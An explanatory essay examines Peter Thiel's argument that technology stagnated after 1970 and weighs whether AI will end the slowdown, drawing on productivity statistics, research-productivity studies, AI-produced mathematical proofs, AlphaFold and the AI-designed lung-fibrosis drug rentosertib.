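# Peter Thiel's stagnation thesis and whether AI will end the slowdown in technology

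## Thiel's stagnation thesis and his judgement of AI

Peter Thiel is an American investor who co-founded the payments company PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, and put early money into Facebook and OpenAI. Since about 2008 he has argued that technological progress in rich countries slowed sharply around 1970, with computing as the one large exception. Fortune (2014) described this "tech stagnation thesis" as the claim that advances in computing and communications have masked disappointing progress in energy, transport, biotechnology, disease prevention and space travel. Artificial intelligence comes out of computing, the part of the economy that by Thiel's account never stagnated, so it would end the slowdown only if its effects spread to everything else.

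Thiel's shorthand for the divide is "bits" (software, data and networks) and "atoms" (energy, transport, medicine, building and manufacturing). In a 2026 interview, he told The Harvard Salient, a student magazine, that in 1967 the word "technology" would have meant computers but also rockets, supersonic aviation, new medicines and the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yield crops. Now it usually means information technology. He thinks the word's meaning narrowed because progress narrowed to fewer fields.

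### The case in "The End of the Future"

According to The Stanford Review's *Is it the End of the Future?*, Thiel set out the argument in "The End of the Future", an essay that National Review, a conservative American magazine, published on 3 October 2011. He admits that almost nobody can judge the state of science directly. He asks who could compare progress in nanotechnology with progress in cryptography or superstring theory, when any one field takes half a lifetime to master (the blog post *Peter Thiel*, 2011, reproduces the passage). He therefore turns to results that an outsider can check.

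The most literal of these is speed. Pollack (2011), in *Whither Hence?*, quotes the essay's account of how sailing ships, railways, cars and aircraft carried people ever faster from the sixteenth century to the twentieth, until the trend reversed. Thiel's example is Concorde, the supersonic airliner that made its last flight in 2003, and he adds that airport security has lengthened journeys since. The example is narrow. Airlines spent those decades making flight cheaper and safer, and from 1973 American rules banned civil supersonic flight over land. Top speed depends on demand and regulation as well as engineering.

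Thiel told a conference in Aspen that "incredible failure" in energy had offset the gains in computing: "To a first order, the two things have cancelled each other out." CNET's *Peter Thiel thinks tech innovation has 'stalled'* reports that his evidence included real oil prices above those of the Carter years. That evidence weakened when oil prices fell by more than half between mid-2014 and early 2016. They fell in large part because American firms had learned to extract oil from shale, which is surely progress in the physical world. Nuclear power is better evidence for his thesis, since American utilities ordered no new reactor for roughly thirty years after 1978.

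In medicine, Thiel correctly points out that life expectancy rises more slowly than it did early in the twentieth century. American life expectancy at birth rose from about 47 years in 1900 to 68 in 1950, but only to 77 by 2000. Much of the first gain, however, came from saving infants and children, who then had decades to live, and a country can do that only once. A drug that gives a seventy-year-old five more years may be the greater scientific feat, but it raises the average far less. Thiel also told the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, that there had been very little progress in cancer research. That is too strong, because American death rates from cancer, adjusted for age, have fallen by about a third since 1991, though part of the decline came from people stopping smoking.

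Thiel also argues that rapid technological progress should make people richer, and that median wages in the United States have disappointed since the early 1970s. Wages alone cannot show that technology has slowed, because the median worker's pay can stand still while the economy grows quickly if the gains go to owners or the best paid. Thiel himself says that inequality rose a great deal over the period, so productivity is a better test.

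### What the productivity figures show

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It rises when workers get more machines to work with, and it rises when the same workers and machines produce more than before. Economists call the second component total factor productivity, or TFP. The standard way to find it starts from a production function:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and α is capital's share of income, roughly a third. A is TFP. In growth rates the equation becomes:

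growth of A = growth of Y − α × growth of K − (1 − α) × growth of L

Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 3% and hours worked by 1%. Labour productivity has grown by about 2%. Capital accounts for 1 point of the output growth and labour for about 0.7, and TFP growth is the remaining 1.3 points or so. Economists use TFP as a proxy for technological progress, but it also includes the effects of better management, the movement of workers from bad firms to good ones, and any errors in measuring the other terms.

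Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, compiled the best-known long series of total factor productivity (TFP) for the United States in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). His series also adjusts for workers' rising education. TFP grew by 1.89% a year from 1920 to 1970 and by 0.64% a year from 1970 to 2014. If the earlier rate had continued, Americans in 2014 would have produced about 70% more with the same labour and capital.

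This is better evidence for stagnation than the examples in Thiel's essay, because it covers the whole economy rather than selected products. It also shows how large the exception for computing was. Within the later period, TFP grew by 0.57% a year until 1994, by 1.03% in the decade to 2004, when firms took up cheap computers and the internet, and by 0.40% in the decade after that. Growth in the decade to 2004 was still only a little over half the rate from 1920 to 1970.

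### Exhausted ideas or a frightened culture

Thiel says questions about why the slowdown happened are "over-determined", meaning that there are more than enough causes, but he sorts the answers into two kinds. The "nature" explanation is that scientists picked the low-hanging fruit and what remains is harder to reach. Gordon holds a version of this view, arguing that electricity, running water and the internal combustion engine could transform daily life only once. The economist Tyler Cowen popularized the fruit metaphor in *The Great Stagnation* (2011). The "nurture" explanation is that the culture changed, with people becoming averse to risk and science becoming, in Thiel's words to The Harvard Salient, "feminized, bureaucratic, and regulated".

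Thiel prefers the nurture explanation, partly, he admits, because it is optimistic, since a culture can change back. He also distrusts the motives behind the rival view, because he thinks scientists with little to show for their work would like to hear that the problems had become too hard. He emphasizes the growth in the number of PhDs, which he contrasts with a flat or falling rate of discovery. His last reason is his experience investing in biotechnology and nuclear power, where he found a fair number of good ideas that a "regulatory gauntlet" kept from use. He argues that if a reactor takes fifteen years to build instead of two, the universities cannot be the whole problem.

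Thiel thinks the regulation is driven by fear. He told the Hoover Institution that the atomic bomb showed science could destroy its makers, and that about twenty-five years later people began to treat technology as a trap. His main example is nuclear power. India tested a bomb in 1974 with the help of reactor technology from Canada and the United States. Thiel believes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's real purpose since then has been to stop the spread of weapons, and that reactor safety is the official story. He says the commission has approved basically no reactor designs in almost fifty years.

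Some of these claims do not fit the facts. The commission has certified several designs since the 1990s, including the Westinghouse AP1000, two of which now run at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Congress created the agency in 1974 chiefly because its predecessor was responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power. Thiel's cultural explanations also fit the timing of the slowdown poorly. He attributes the twenty-five-year delay to childhood reading, saying that the baby boomers grew up on Dr. Seuss while earlier children read Tintin and the Hardy Boys. But the oldest boomers were 24 in 1970, too young to be running laboratories, companies or agencies when the slowdown began. Women then received only a small minority of American doctorates in science and engineering, so "feminization" also came too late to explain it. His simpler claim that permits, trials and litigation became slower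 and more expensive has considerable support, at least in nuclear power and construction, but we cannot tell from an investor's anecdotes how much of the fall in TFP growth it explains.

How much AI can help depends heavily on which explanation is right. If good ideas have become hard to find, AI that searches for them faster directly addresses the cause of the slowdown. If regulators and timid institutions are blocking ideas that already exist, AI adds to the number of blocked ideas. Thiel favors the second explanation, which gives him a reason to doubt that AI will end the slowdown, however capable it becomes.

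### Objections to the premise

People worried about stagnation before it began. *Peter Thiel Is Wrong About the Future* quotes the management writer Peter Drucker, who complained in 1967 that the main growth industries of the previous fifty years, except plastics, had rested on technology well known in 1913. Drucker was writing near the end of the fastest half-century of TFP growth in Gordon's series. The critique also notes that a majority of Americans thought the Apollo moon programme worth its cost only in July 1969, the month of the landing. This weakens Thiel's argument to the Hoover Institution, where he cited a "profound sense of stagnation" as evidence, because people can evidently feel stuck during a boom. It also suggests that the supposedly lost culture of technological daring was weaker than it seemed, though it does not change the productivity figures.

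Other critics dispute the figures themselves. Gross domestic product counts what people pay for, so free web searches, online maps and video calls barely register. If free digital goods make up a growing part of what people value, the statistics will understate progress by more each year.

In *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (2016), David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf found that statisticians understate the improvement of computers and related equipment, but that they also did so before the slowdown of the mid-2000s. America made more of its own hardware in the earlier years, so correcting the error raises growth more in those years than in later ones and makes the slowdown slightly larger. Free services do benefit people, but mostly in their leisure time, and this does not mean that firms are getting more output from their workers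 and machines.

In a 2017 paper, Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, estimated that US output was about $3 trillion a year lower than it would have been if productivity growth had not slowed after 2004. Estimates of what consumers gain from the internet and similar technologies were far smaller. Syverson also found that productivity growth had slowed in dozens of countries, and that the size of the slowdown was unrelated to how much information technology a country made or used. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that unmeasured gains from technology explain the slowdown.

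Both papers deal with the years after 2004. The objection hardly applies to the slowdown that began around 1970, because people in 1975 had no free digital services for statisticians to miss. Statisticians did miss other things, such as better medical treatment, but they had missed those before 1970 as well, and an error of constant size cannot make measured growth slow down.

Dietrich Vollrath, an economist at the University of Houston, accepts the slowdown but denies that it is a failure. In *Fully Grown* (2020), he notes that growth in American output per person fell from a little over 2% a year in the second half of the twentieth century to about 1% after 2000. He traces the largest part of the drop to an ageing population, smaller families and the end of the great expansion in schooling, and another part to the shift of spending towards services, where productivity tends to rise slowly.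 He sees these changes as consequences of success, because people grew rich enough to have fewer children and goods became so cheap that households had money left for services.

I would not read this as a refutation of Thiel, because Vollrath is mostly explaining something else.

This refutes less of Thiel's thesis than it may seem to. The slowdown Vollrath describes begins in 2000 and is in output per person, which falls when a smaller share of people work. Gordon's TFP figures already exclude the effects of hours worked and schooling, so ageing cannot explain why they dropped after 1970. The shift to services can explain some of the drop, because it lowers average growth even when every industry improves at its old pace, but Vollrath himself estimates that its share is modest.

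The most damaging objection is that physical technology has also advanced. *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel’s Myth of Stagnation* (2025) grants that rigid institutions have held back high-speed rail and nuclear plants, but disputes the sharp line between bits and atoms. Solar panels and lithium-ion battery packs each became roughly 90% cheaper in the 2010s. SpaceX, in which Thiel invested, lands and reuses its rocket boosters. Thiel himself calls the mRNA vaccine an "impressive breakthrough in biotech" and has suggested a ticker-tape parade for its inventors.

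Such progress can coexist with poor productivity figures because an industry adds to the economy's TFP growth roughly in proportion to its sales relative to GDP. If an industry with sales worth 0.5% of GDP raises its productivity by 20% a year, which is extremely fast, it adds only a tenth of a percentage point. Rockets and solar panels are small industries. In construction, which is a large one, Austan Goolsbee and Syverson found in 2023 that American output per worker was lower in 2020 than in 1970. Thiel's thesis therefore holds in a weaker form than he tends to give it. Physical technology progressed, in places very fast, but too little of that progress reached the industries where people spend most of their money.

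### From complement to substitute

In *Zero to One* (2014), a book on start-ups written with Blake Masters, Thiel argued that computers would mostly complement workers, making their labour more valuable, and would rarely replace them, because people and computers are good at such different things. His example was fraud detection at PayPal, where software flagged suspicious payments and human analysts made the final decision. By 2024 his view had shifted somewhat. Fortune's *Peter Thiel previously warned AI is a bigger threat to tech roles* (2026) describes an interview with Cowen that year in which Thiel said he expected AI to threaten technical workers more than creative ones.

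Thiel discussed AI and stagnation together in June 2025 on the podcast of Ross Douthat, a conservative columnist at the New York Times (Fortune, 2026). Douthat makes a related argument in *The Decadent Society* (2020), where he calls a rich, technically advanced society "decadent" when it has stopped progressing. The symptoms are economic and technological stagnation, birth rates too low to replace the population, political institutions that cannot act, and a culture that repeats itself. Douthat thinks such a society can last a long time, with digital entertainment and drugs keeping people quiet. Thiel doubts that stagnation is sustainable because, as he told The Harvard Salient, budget deficits and student debt presuppose a lot of future growth.

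Douthat asks whether AI will break this pattern or deepen it. Complex's *Peter Thiel Hesitates When Asked if the Human Race Should Survive* reports that Douthat asked Thiel whether AI might itself stagnate and prove "highly intelligent, but creative in a conformist way". In a Times column that April, Douthat had described a more violent prospect, in which digital technology, including AI, wipes out customs, institutions and even nations that people make no deliberate effort to preserve. Both could happen if AI displaced old ways of living and supplied only more of the same culture.

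On the podcast, Thiel said people should be trying AI because "the alternative is total stagnation". But he ranked it with the internet of the late 1990s and doubted that it would be enough to end the slowdown. Gordon's figures support that doubt if the comparison is right. The internet decade raised TFP growth by about half a percentage point a year, and growth then fell below its earlier rate. A repeat would help but would still leave the economy well short of its pace before 1970. Thiel's ranking was a rough judgement, though, and AI has advanced a great deal since he made it in mid-2025.

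By December 2025 Thiel had reversed the position he took in *Zero to One*. In The Spectator's *‘I’ve been allergic to AI for a long time’* (2025), he called AI "probably more of a substitute than a complement" to human labour. He expected a few large companies to capture much of the return, and many people to experience AI as zero-sum. He did not think it was big enough to close the American budget deficit. He also thought limits in the physical world of atoms would hold back progress in bits, because data centres need electricity and regulation makes new supply hard to build, which could lead to inflation. Even so, he saw no other source of growth and said "we would be out of our minds not to take it".

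Thiel's shift from seeing AI as a complement to workers to seeing it as a substitute mainly reflects a worry about who gets the money, rather than a loss of faith in AI as progress. When a machine takes over a task, output per hour in that task goes up, and Thiel elsewhere treats this as a good sign. He told The Harvard Salient that Luddites, the people who want to smash machines, are a symptom of a society where "some actual progress is being made", and complained that a waiter or a kindergarten teacher works much as one did a century ago. By that standard, an AI that replaces workers is better evidence against stagnation than one that assists them. However, displaced workers may end up in those same unchanging service jobs, which would pull average productivity back down.

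Thiel still opposes restraint. Tuddenham (2026), in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*, reported that he described AI regulation as a step toward a "one world government". Yet when The Harvard Salient asked him what could undo the stagnation, he put his hope in private companies, which he thought still had room "at the margins" to make scientific and technological progress. He cited AI as a field that universities should have led but did not, rather than as the answer to stagnation. He was firmer that the companies' success must be measurable, whether by plane speeds, cancer cures or output per head.

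## Whether AI speeds up research

Thiel uses simple arithmetic to argue that science has declined. He told The Harvard Salient that universities produce around 100 times as many PhDs as they did in the 1920s, the decade of quantum mechanics and penicillin. If science still advances as fast as it did then, the average scientist's productivity has fallen by 99%.

The division is correct, but the inputs are crude. Many people with doctorates never do research after their thesis, and many researchers in the 1920s had no doctorate. Nobody can add up progress across physics and medicine, so the premise that total progress has stayed level is a guess. Four economists have made the comparison field by field with better data, and their estimate for the American economy as a whole was surprisingly close to Thiel's.

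### How fast research productivity has fallen

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split progress into two factors:

growth in ideas = research productivity × effective researchers

The equation is true by definition, and it is useful because economists can measure two of its three terms. Growth in ideas is usually the yearly percentage improvement in something countable, such as the transistors on a chip or the bushels from an acre. To estimate the number of effective researchers, the economists divided research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers, which gives roughly the number of people the money could hire. Research productivity is growth in ideas divided by the number of effective researchers.

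The clearest result is for computer chips. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip grew steadily by about 35% a year, doubling about every two years, a pattern engineers call Moore's law. But the industry needed 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971 to sustain that growth, so research productivity fell by 6.8% a year, to about an eighteenth of its original level.

Crop yields rose steadily too, while spending on better seeds rose much faster. Between 1969 and 2009, research productivity fell by 3.4% a year for cotton and by 9.9% for corn. The declines are smaller if researchers working on pests and weeds are also counted, and by that measure cotton research became slightly more productive.

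In medicine, the number of drugs with a new active ingredient, relative to research effort, fell by about 3.5% a year from 1970 to 2015. The economists also counted the years of life saved by falling cancer mortality for every 100,000 people, and divided them by the number of clinical trials. The ratio fell from more than eight in 1985 to just over one in 2006. By this measure, though, cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so the decline has not been steady.

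Bloom and colleagues measured ideas across the American economy by growth in total factor productivity. By that measure, research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, or about 5% a year. That is a total fall of 98%, compared with Thiel's figure of 99%.

One objection is that measuring progress in percentages biases the result toward a slowdown. A farmer who adds two bushels an acre every year has a falling growth rate, even though the yearly gain is constant. This may account for some of the measured decline in crops. But the cancer series counts years of life, which are absolute amounts, and it also fell after 1985. Percentages are also the right unit for Thiel's question of why income growth slowed.

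The chip result counts against Thiel's preferred explanation, which blames timid institutions and regulators. Chipmakers are private firms in fierce competition, and no agency has to approve a smaller transistor before they sell it. If fear and bureaucracy were the main cause of falling research productivity, chip research should have avoided the decline. Instead, it shows one of the steeper declines, even though Thiel exempts computing from stagnation. Computing kept its pace because firms kept paying for more researchers. This favours the view that good ideas get harder to find.

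### How long a boost from AI would last

Suppose research productivity in some field falls by 5% a year. After 14 years it is at 0.95^14, or 49%, of its starting level. Now suppose AI doubles the effective number of researchers once, and the number then stays constant. If ideas in the field were growing by 1% a year, growth jumps to 2%, then slides back to 1% in about 14 years and keeps falling. The field keeps what it gained, having improved by a little over 20% in those 14 years, against about 10% without AI.

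Research effort would have to rise by slightly more than 5% a year to hold growth at 2%, and by more than that to make growth accelerate. US research effort grew by about 4.3% a year from the 1930s to the 2000s, close to the 5% rate, and TFP growth still slowed.

The outcome may be a little worse. If productivity falls because researchers have used up the easier discoveries, it falls with each discovery rather than with time, so faster research will make it fall faster. In the example, productivity would start declining at 10% a year instead of 5%, and the benefit of the doubling would last about ten years.

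Even so, anything that runs on computers can easily grow by more than 5% a year. Raising and training a new scientist takes about 25 years, while a company can run another copy of a model as soon as it has the chips. If AI can do a researcher's whole job, research effort could outpace the decline for a long time. If it can do only part of the job, extra copies will help until the remaining part limits progress.

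### Claims of a compressed century

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known prediction of this kind in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He expects AI to compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 (quoted in *Levers for Biological Progress*, Asimov Press). He calls this the "compressed 21st century" (*Dario Amodei on powerful AI*, 2024). The 5 to 10 years would begin only when "powerful AI" arrives, which he describes as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields.

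Amodei argues that a small number of inventions drive much of the progress in biology, such as CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. He thinks such inventions come perhaps once a year, and he points out that a tiny group of scientists makes them, often the same people repeatedly, "suggesting skill and not random search". If biology lacks skill, then a very large number of skilled AI scientists should greatly raise the rate. This is a good argument, but repeated success also has other causes, since a scientist who makes one famous discovery gets more money and better students for the next.

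He also acknowledges limits. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, so some experiments take a fixed time however clever the experimenter. Some questions lack data, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and habits slow progress further. Because of these limits, he settles on a speedup of about tenfold and is very sceptical that AI could fit a century of progress into a single year.

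Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for using AI to predict protein structures, has made similar predictions. In April 2025 he told the American television programme 60 Minutes that an end to disease was within reach, perhaps in the next decade or so, and that AI could cut the time to design a drug from years to months or even weeks. That August he told the Guardian that AI's effects might be ten times as large as the Industrial Revolution's and arrive ten times as fast. Amodei's prediction is easier to test because it applies a specific factor to a specific field. Both men lead companies that sell AI, which is a reason to check their predictions against results.

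### What AI has done in mathematics

Results in mathematics have exceeded predictions. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 were solved in six months. That is more than mathematicians solved from 1992 to 2025, when they solved at most four in a year. People working without AI solved seven of the 95 top-300 problems solved in 2026, according to a passage from the same analysis quoted in Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026). The article equates the six months with 25 years of earlier progress. That is about fifty times the earlier pace, while Amodei's prediction for biology requires a tenfold speedup.

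The most famous of these problems is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's Claude models. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the hypothesis was stated correctly in Mathlib, Lean's standard library, and dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools then confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved matched the one in Mathlib exactly, and several proof checkers written by different programmers accepted the whole argument.

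OpenAI had released a much larger batch in early October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes 372 results from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave its model, a 9% success rate. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. Of the 372, 42% come with complete Lean proofs. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs, which is normal for research mathematics.

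The cost of these results may matter more than their number. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, all 4,000 attempts cost at most $4 million, about as much as employing a few dozen researchers for a year.

Only 21% of the results in OpenAI's batch are counterexamples, although some mathematicians suspected that AI was mainly refuting conjectures that a single counterexample can disprove. Similarly, djbinder found that counterexamples were about a fifth of AI's results in the top 300, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

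It is harder to say how much progress this represents. Famous open problems are a backlog that mathematicians built up over generations, and AI is clearing it. At 32 every six months, AI would solve the other 68 on the list in little more than a year. That pace doesn't show how fast mathematics will move once the backlog is gone, which depends on whether AI also proposes worthwhile new problems and theories.

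A proof can also be correct before anybody has learned much from it. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, knew of no direct practical implications of OpenAI's results. One result is a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation that engineers use constantly, but the gain is so slight that he does not expect anyone to deploy the method soon. But in *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that practical uses would come if mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 papers. Understanding them would take people a long time, unless they left that work to AI as well.

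### Why laboratory science is different

Mathematics suits AI because checking a proof is quick, inexpensive and conclusive. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independent checker verified the entire proof in under 28 minutes. An AI system can therefore try thousands of approaches a day, discarding those that fail, entirely on a computer. A biologist testing an idea about a gene has to grow cells and may wait months for a result that is still ambiguous.

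A disputed discovery from September 2026 shows a limit of computation in research. Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. That is nearly 20,000 hours of searching, or ten years of full-time work for one person. But when CNN reported on the controversy in October, nobody knew what the system did, and finding out would require experiments.

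The dispute is about credit. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, but suspected that people had steered the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told the New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them. If Rodríguez Mestre is right, the episode is weaker evidence that AI discovers things people would have missed, but it could still be evidence that AI finds things faster.

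The bottleneck, the step that AI doesn't speed up, limits how much faster a whole project can go. If a biology project takes three months of reading, planning, analysis and writing and seven months of experiments, AI that does the desk work ten times faster cuts the total from ten months to 7.3. Even infinitely fast AI would cut it only to seven. To reach Amodei's factor of ten, the experiments would also have to shrink from seven months to about three weeks. In *AI won’t fix a broken system*, Requarth borrows a comparison to adding lanes to a road when traffic is queueing at a tollbooth.

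Amodei's answer is that AI could act as a virtual biologist rather than a tool for analysing data. It would choose better experiments, direct the people or machines that carry them out, and invent new methods of measurement. Such a system could make many experiments unnecessary and run others in parallel. The arithmetic does not rule this out, but most of the gain would have to come from the laboratory half of the work, where there is the least evidence that AI helps.

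The broadest evidence on the natural sciences comes from *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which covers 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025. A language model trained for the study identified the papers that used AI, and experts checked samples of its choices. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations.

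The gap may arise because ambitious scientists adopt new tools sooner, so it does not establish a threefold speed-up. It persisted when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish that AI caused it. Paper counts are also a poor measure of knowledge. AI-assisted work made up only 0.75% of the total, and most of it used methods older than today's language models, so we cannot infer from the study how current systems affect a whole field.

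Its other main finding is that AI papers cover a narrower range of topics. The researchers turned each title and abstract into a point in a mathematical space where similar papers lie close together, then measured how far batches of papers spread out from their centre. Batches of AI papers spread 4.63% less than batches of other papers. Papers citing the same AI study were also 22% less likely to cite one another. The most likely reason for the narrowing is that AI works best where data are plentiful, so scientists who use it concentrate in those areas. But the narrowing is small, and it is relative to other papers. Science as a whole may not have narrowed if the AI papers were additional to work that scientists would have done anyway.

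AlphaFold2 offers a better test, because it reached an entire field almost at once. Proteins are chains that fold into complicated shapes, and biologists used to need long and expensive experiments to determine each protein's shape. In July 2021 DeepMind released predicted structures for hundreds of thousands of proteins. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) compared proteins that had no known structure before the release with proteins that already had one. The predictions mostly added information about the first group, so a difference that appeared between the groups afterwards probably came from AlphaFold2.

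Basic research on proteins that had no known structure rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on other proteins. Sun, Choi and Yin studied the same release in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* and also found that AI widened the field. The conflict with the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found is smaller than it seems, because they think AI draws scientists towards plentiful data, and AlphaFold2 supplied data on proteins that had none. But a relative rise shows only that biologists changed what they worked on, not that biology as a whole sped up.

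Hill and Stein found that after AlphaFold2 came out, biologists kept determining protein structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before, using its predictions to help. Hill told Kellogg Insight that AI has trouble with some variations and pieces of proteins, that experiments also have faults, and that the two together give more confidence than either alone.

The effect weakens as research moves toward practical use. Hill and Stein found no evidence so far that early-stage drug development had turned to the newly mapped proteins. The Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy, found that work building on AlphaFold2 had only a moderate and mixed effect on patents, clinical articles and research on diseases. Larger effects may take more time to appear. Hill and Stein's data end in 2024, according to NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*, and three years is a short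 time for a drug company to choose a new target and begin work on it.

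## Whether AI advances reach energy, medicine and machines

### A drug from target to trial

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis, and existing drugs slow the decline without reversing it. McTiernan reported in *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* (2026) that the drug's target and chemical structure both came from AI, and that it is the first such drug to reach phase 3, the large trials on which regulators usually base approval.

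Insilico Medicine used software to look for a drug target, a molecule in the body that a drug can act on. The software combined data on scarred tissue with published papers and patents, and ranked an enzyme called TNIK first. A second program generated molecules that might block the enzyme, and chemists made and tested the promising ones. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren et al., 2024) reported that getting from a target to a drug candidate took about 18 months. Insilico Medicine (2026) puts the usual time for early-stage discovery at two and a half to four years. If that is right, AI saved one to two and a half years.

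Testing in people has gone at an ordinary pace. Insilico Medicine's paper *AI Meets IPF* reports that the phase 2a trial took nine months from June 2023 to enrol 71 patients, and that the last patient finished in August 2024. The company announced the first dose of the phase 3 trial on 9 September 2026. In that trial, 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres will take either rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks. If each centre recruits as fast as the 22 sites in the earlier trial did, enrolment will take about 19 months and the last patient will finish in spring 2029. The project, which started around 2019, will have taken about ten years by then, compared with perhaps eleven or twelve without AI.

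The evidence for rentosertib comes from its phase 2a trial. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, randomly assigned patients to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking what. The trial mainly tested safety. Adverse events affected 72% to 83% of patients on the drug and 71% on placebo, and those that most often led patients to stop treatment were liver toxicity and diarrhoea. The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the volume of air a person can forcibly breathe out. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 ml in the 17 on placebo.

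The review *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* points out that the gain exceeds the roughly 80 ml that counts as clinically important. But with so few patients, chance could explain it. The 95% confidence interval ran from 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the highest dose and from −116.1 to 75.6 ml for the placebo. A rough calculation from those figures gives a difference of 119 ml between the groups, with an interval from about −10 to 250 ml, which includes zero.

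Other drugs have looked as good at this stage. *Oral therapy GRI-0621 boosts lung function, repairs tissue in IPF*, in Pulmonary Fibrosis News, describes a 12-week trial with 35 patients in which GRI-0621 beat placebo by 99 ml. An earlier candidate, ziritaxestat, also seemed to preserve lung capacity over 12 weeks in 23 patients, but its makers stopped the phase 3 trials in 2021 because the benefits no longer justified the risks. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes an American trial of rentosertib in 60 patients, which would help show whether the result holds outside China.

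About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so AI could do more good by picking better candidates than by picking them sooner. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had passed phase 1, well above the industry's usual rate. Only four of ten had passed phase 2, which is about average. Phase 1 mainly tests whether people tolerate a drug, while phase 2 is usually the first real test of whether the theory of the disease behind it is right. The samples are small, but they suggest that AI has become good at chemistry sooner than at biology. Computational design has already got further where the biology is well understood. Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib, which acts on a known target, succeeded in phase 3 in 2025.

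### The FDA and the double-blind trial

Thiel blames the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. He told The Harvard Salient that he suspects the FDA cannot approve many blockbuster drugs because paying for them would bankrupt the country. He would drop the requirement for double-blind trials and let people use any drug that is safe.

His suspicion is hard to reconcile with the FDA's approval of semaglutide and tirzepatide, two extremely expensive drugs for diabetes and obesity that tens of millions of Americans could take. The FDA also cannot have caused most of rentosertib's delays, because the main trials are in China. Those trials are slow because lung scarring takes months to get measurably worse. Under Thiel's rule, ziritaxestat's maker could have sold it after early trials to patients with a few years to live, before anyone learned that it did not work.

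Thiel also told The Harvard Salient that he had invested in psychedelic drug companies because he expected them to "hack" the double-blind trial, since patients would know whether they had taken the drug or a placebo. He complains that the FDA recognized this and tightened its safety demands. But patients who know they have taken a drug tend to report feeling better whether or not it works, so the agency had good reason to be suspicious.

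In *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024), a transcript of an interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan, Thiel gives dementia as an example of a field that has been "regulated to death". But the FDA has sometimes been too lenient with dementia drugs. In 2021 it approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease against the advice of its outside experts. Approval could not make up for scientists' poor understanding of the disease. Few doctors prescribed the drug, and its maker abandoned it in 2024.

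Even an approved drug may not be widely used. Drug Discovery News' *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment* notes that two existing drugs for lung scarring are about to become cheaper as their patents expire, which would make them hard for a new drug to replace.

### Reactors and power for data centres

Regulation is more plausibly the bottleneck in energy, and Thiel told The Spectator that new types of nuclear power would need some deregulation of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. One test is the sodium-cooled reactor that TerraPower, a company Bill Gates co-founded, applied to build in Kemmerer, Wyoming, in March 2024. The commission issued a construction permit about two years later.

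By then a fuel shortage had already delayed the project. TerraPower had planned to open the plant in 2028, but in December 2022, before applying for its permit, it announced a delay of at least two years. The reactor needs more highly enriched uranium than ordinary plants use. Only Russia sold that fuel commercially, and TerraPower stopped relying on Russian supplies after the invasion of Ukraine.

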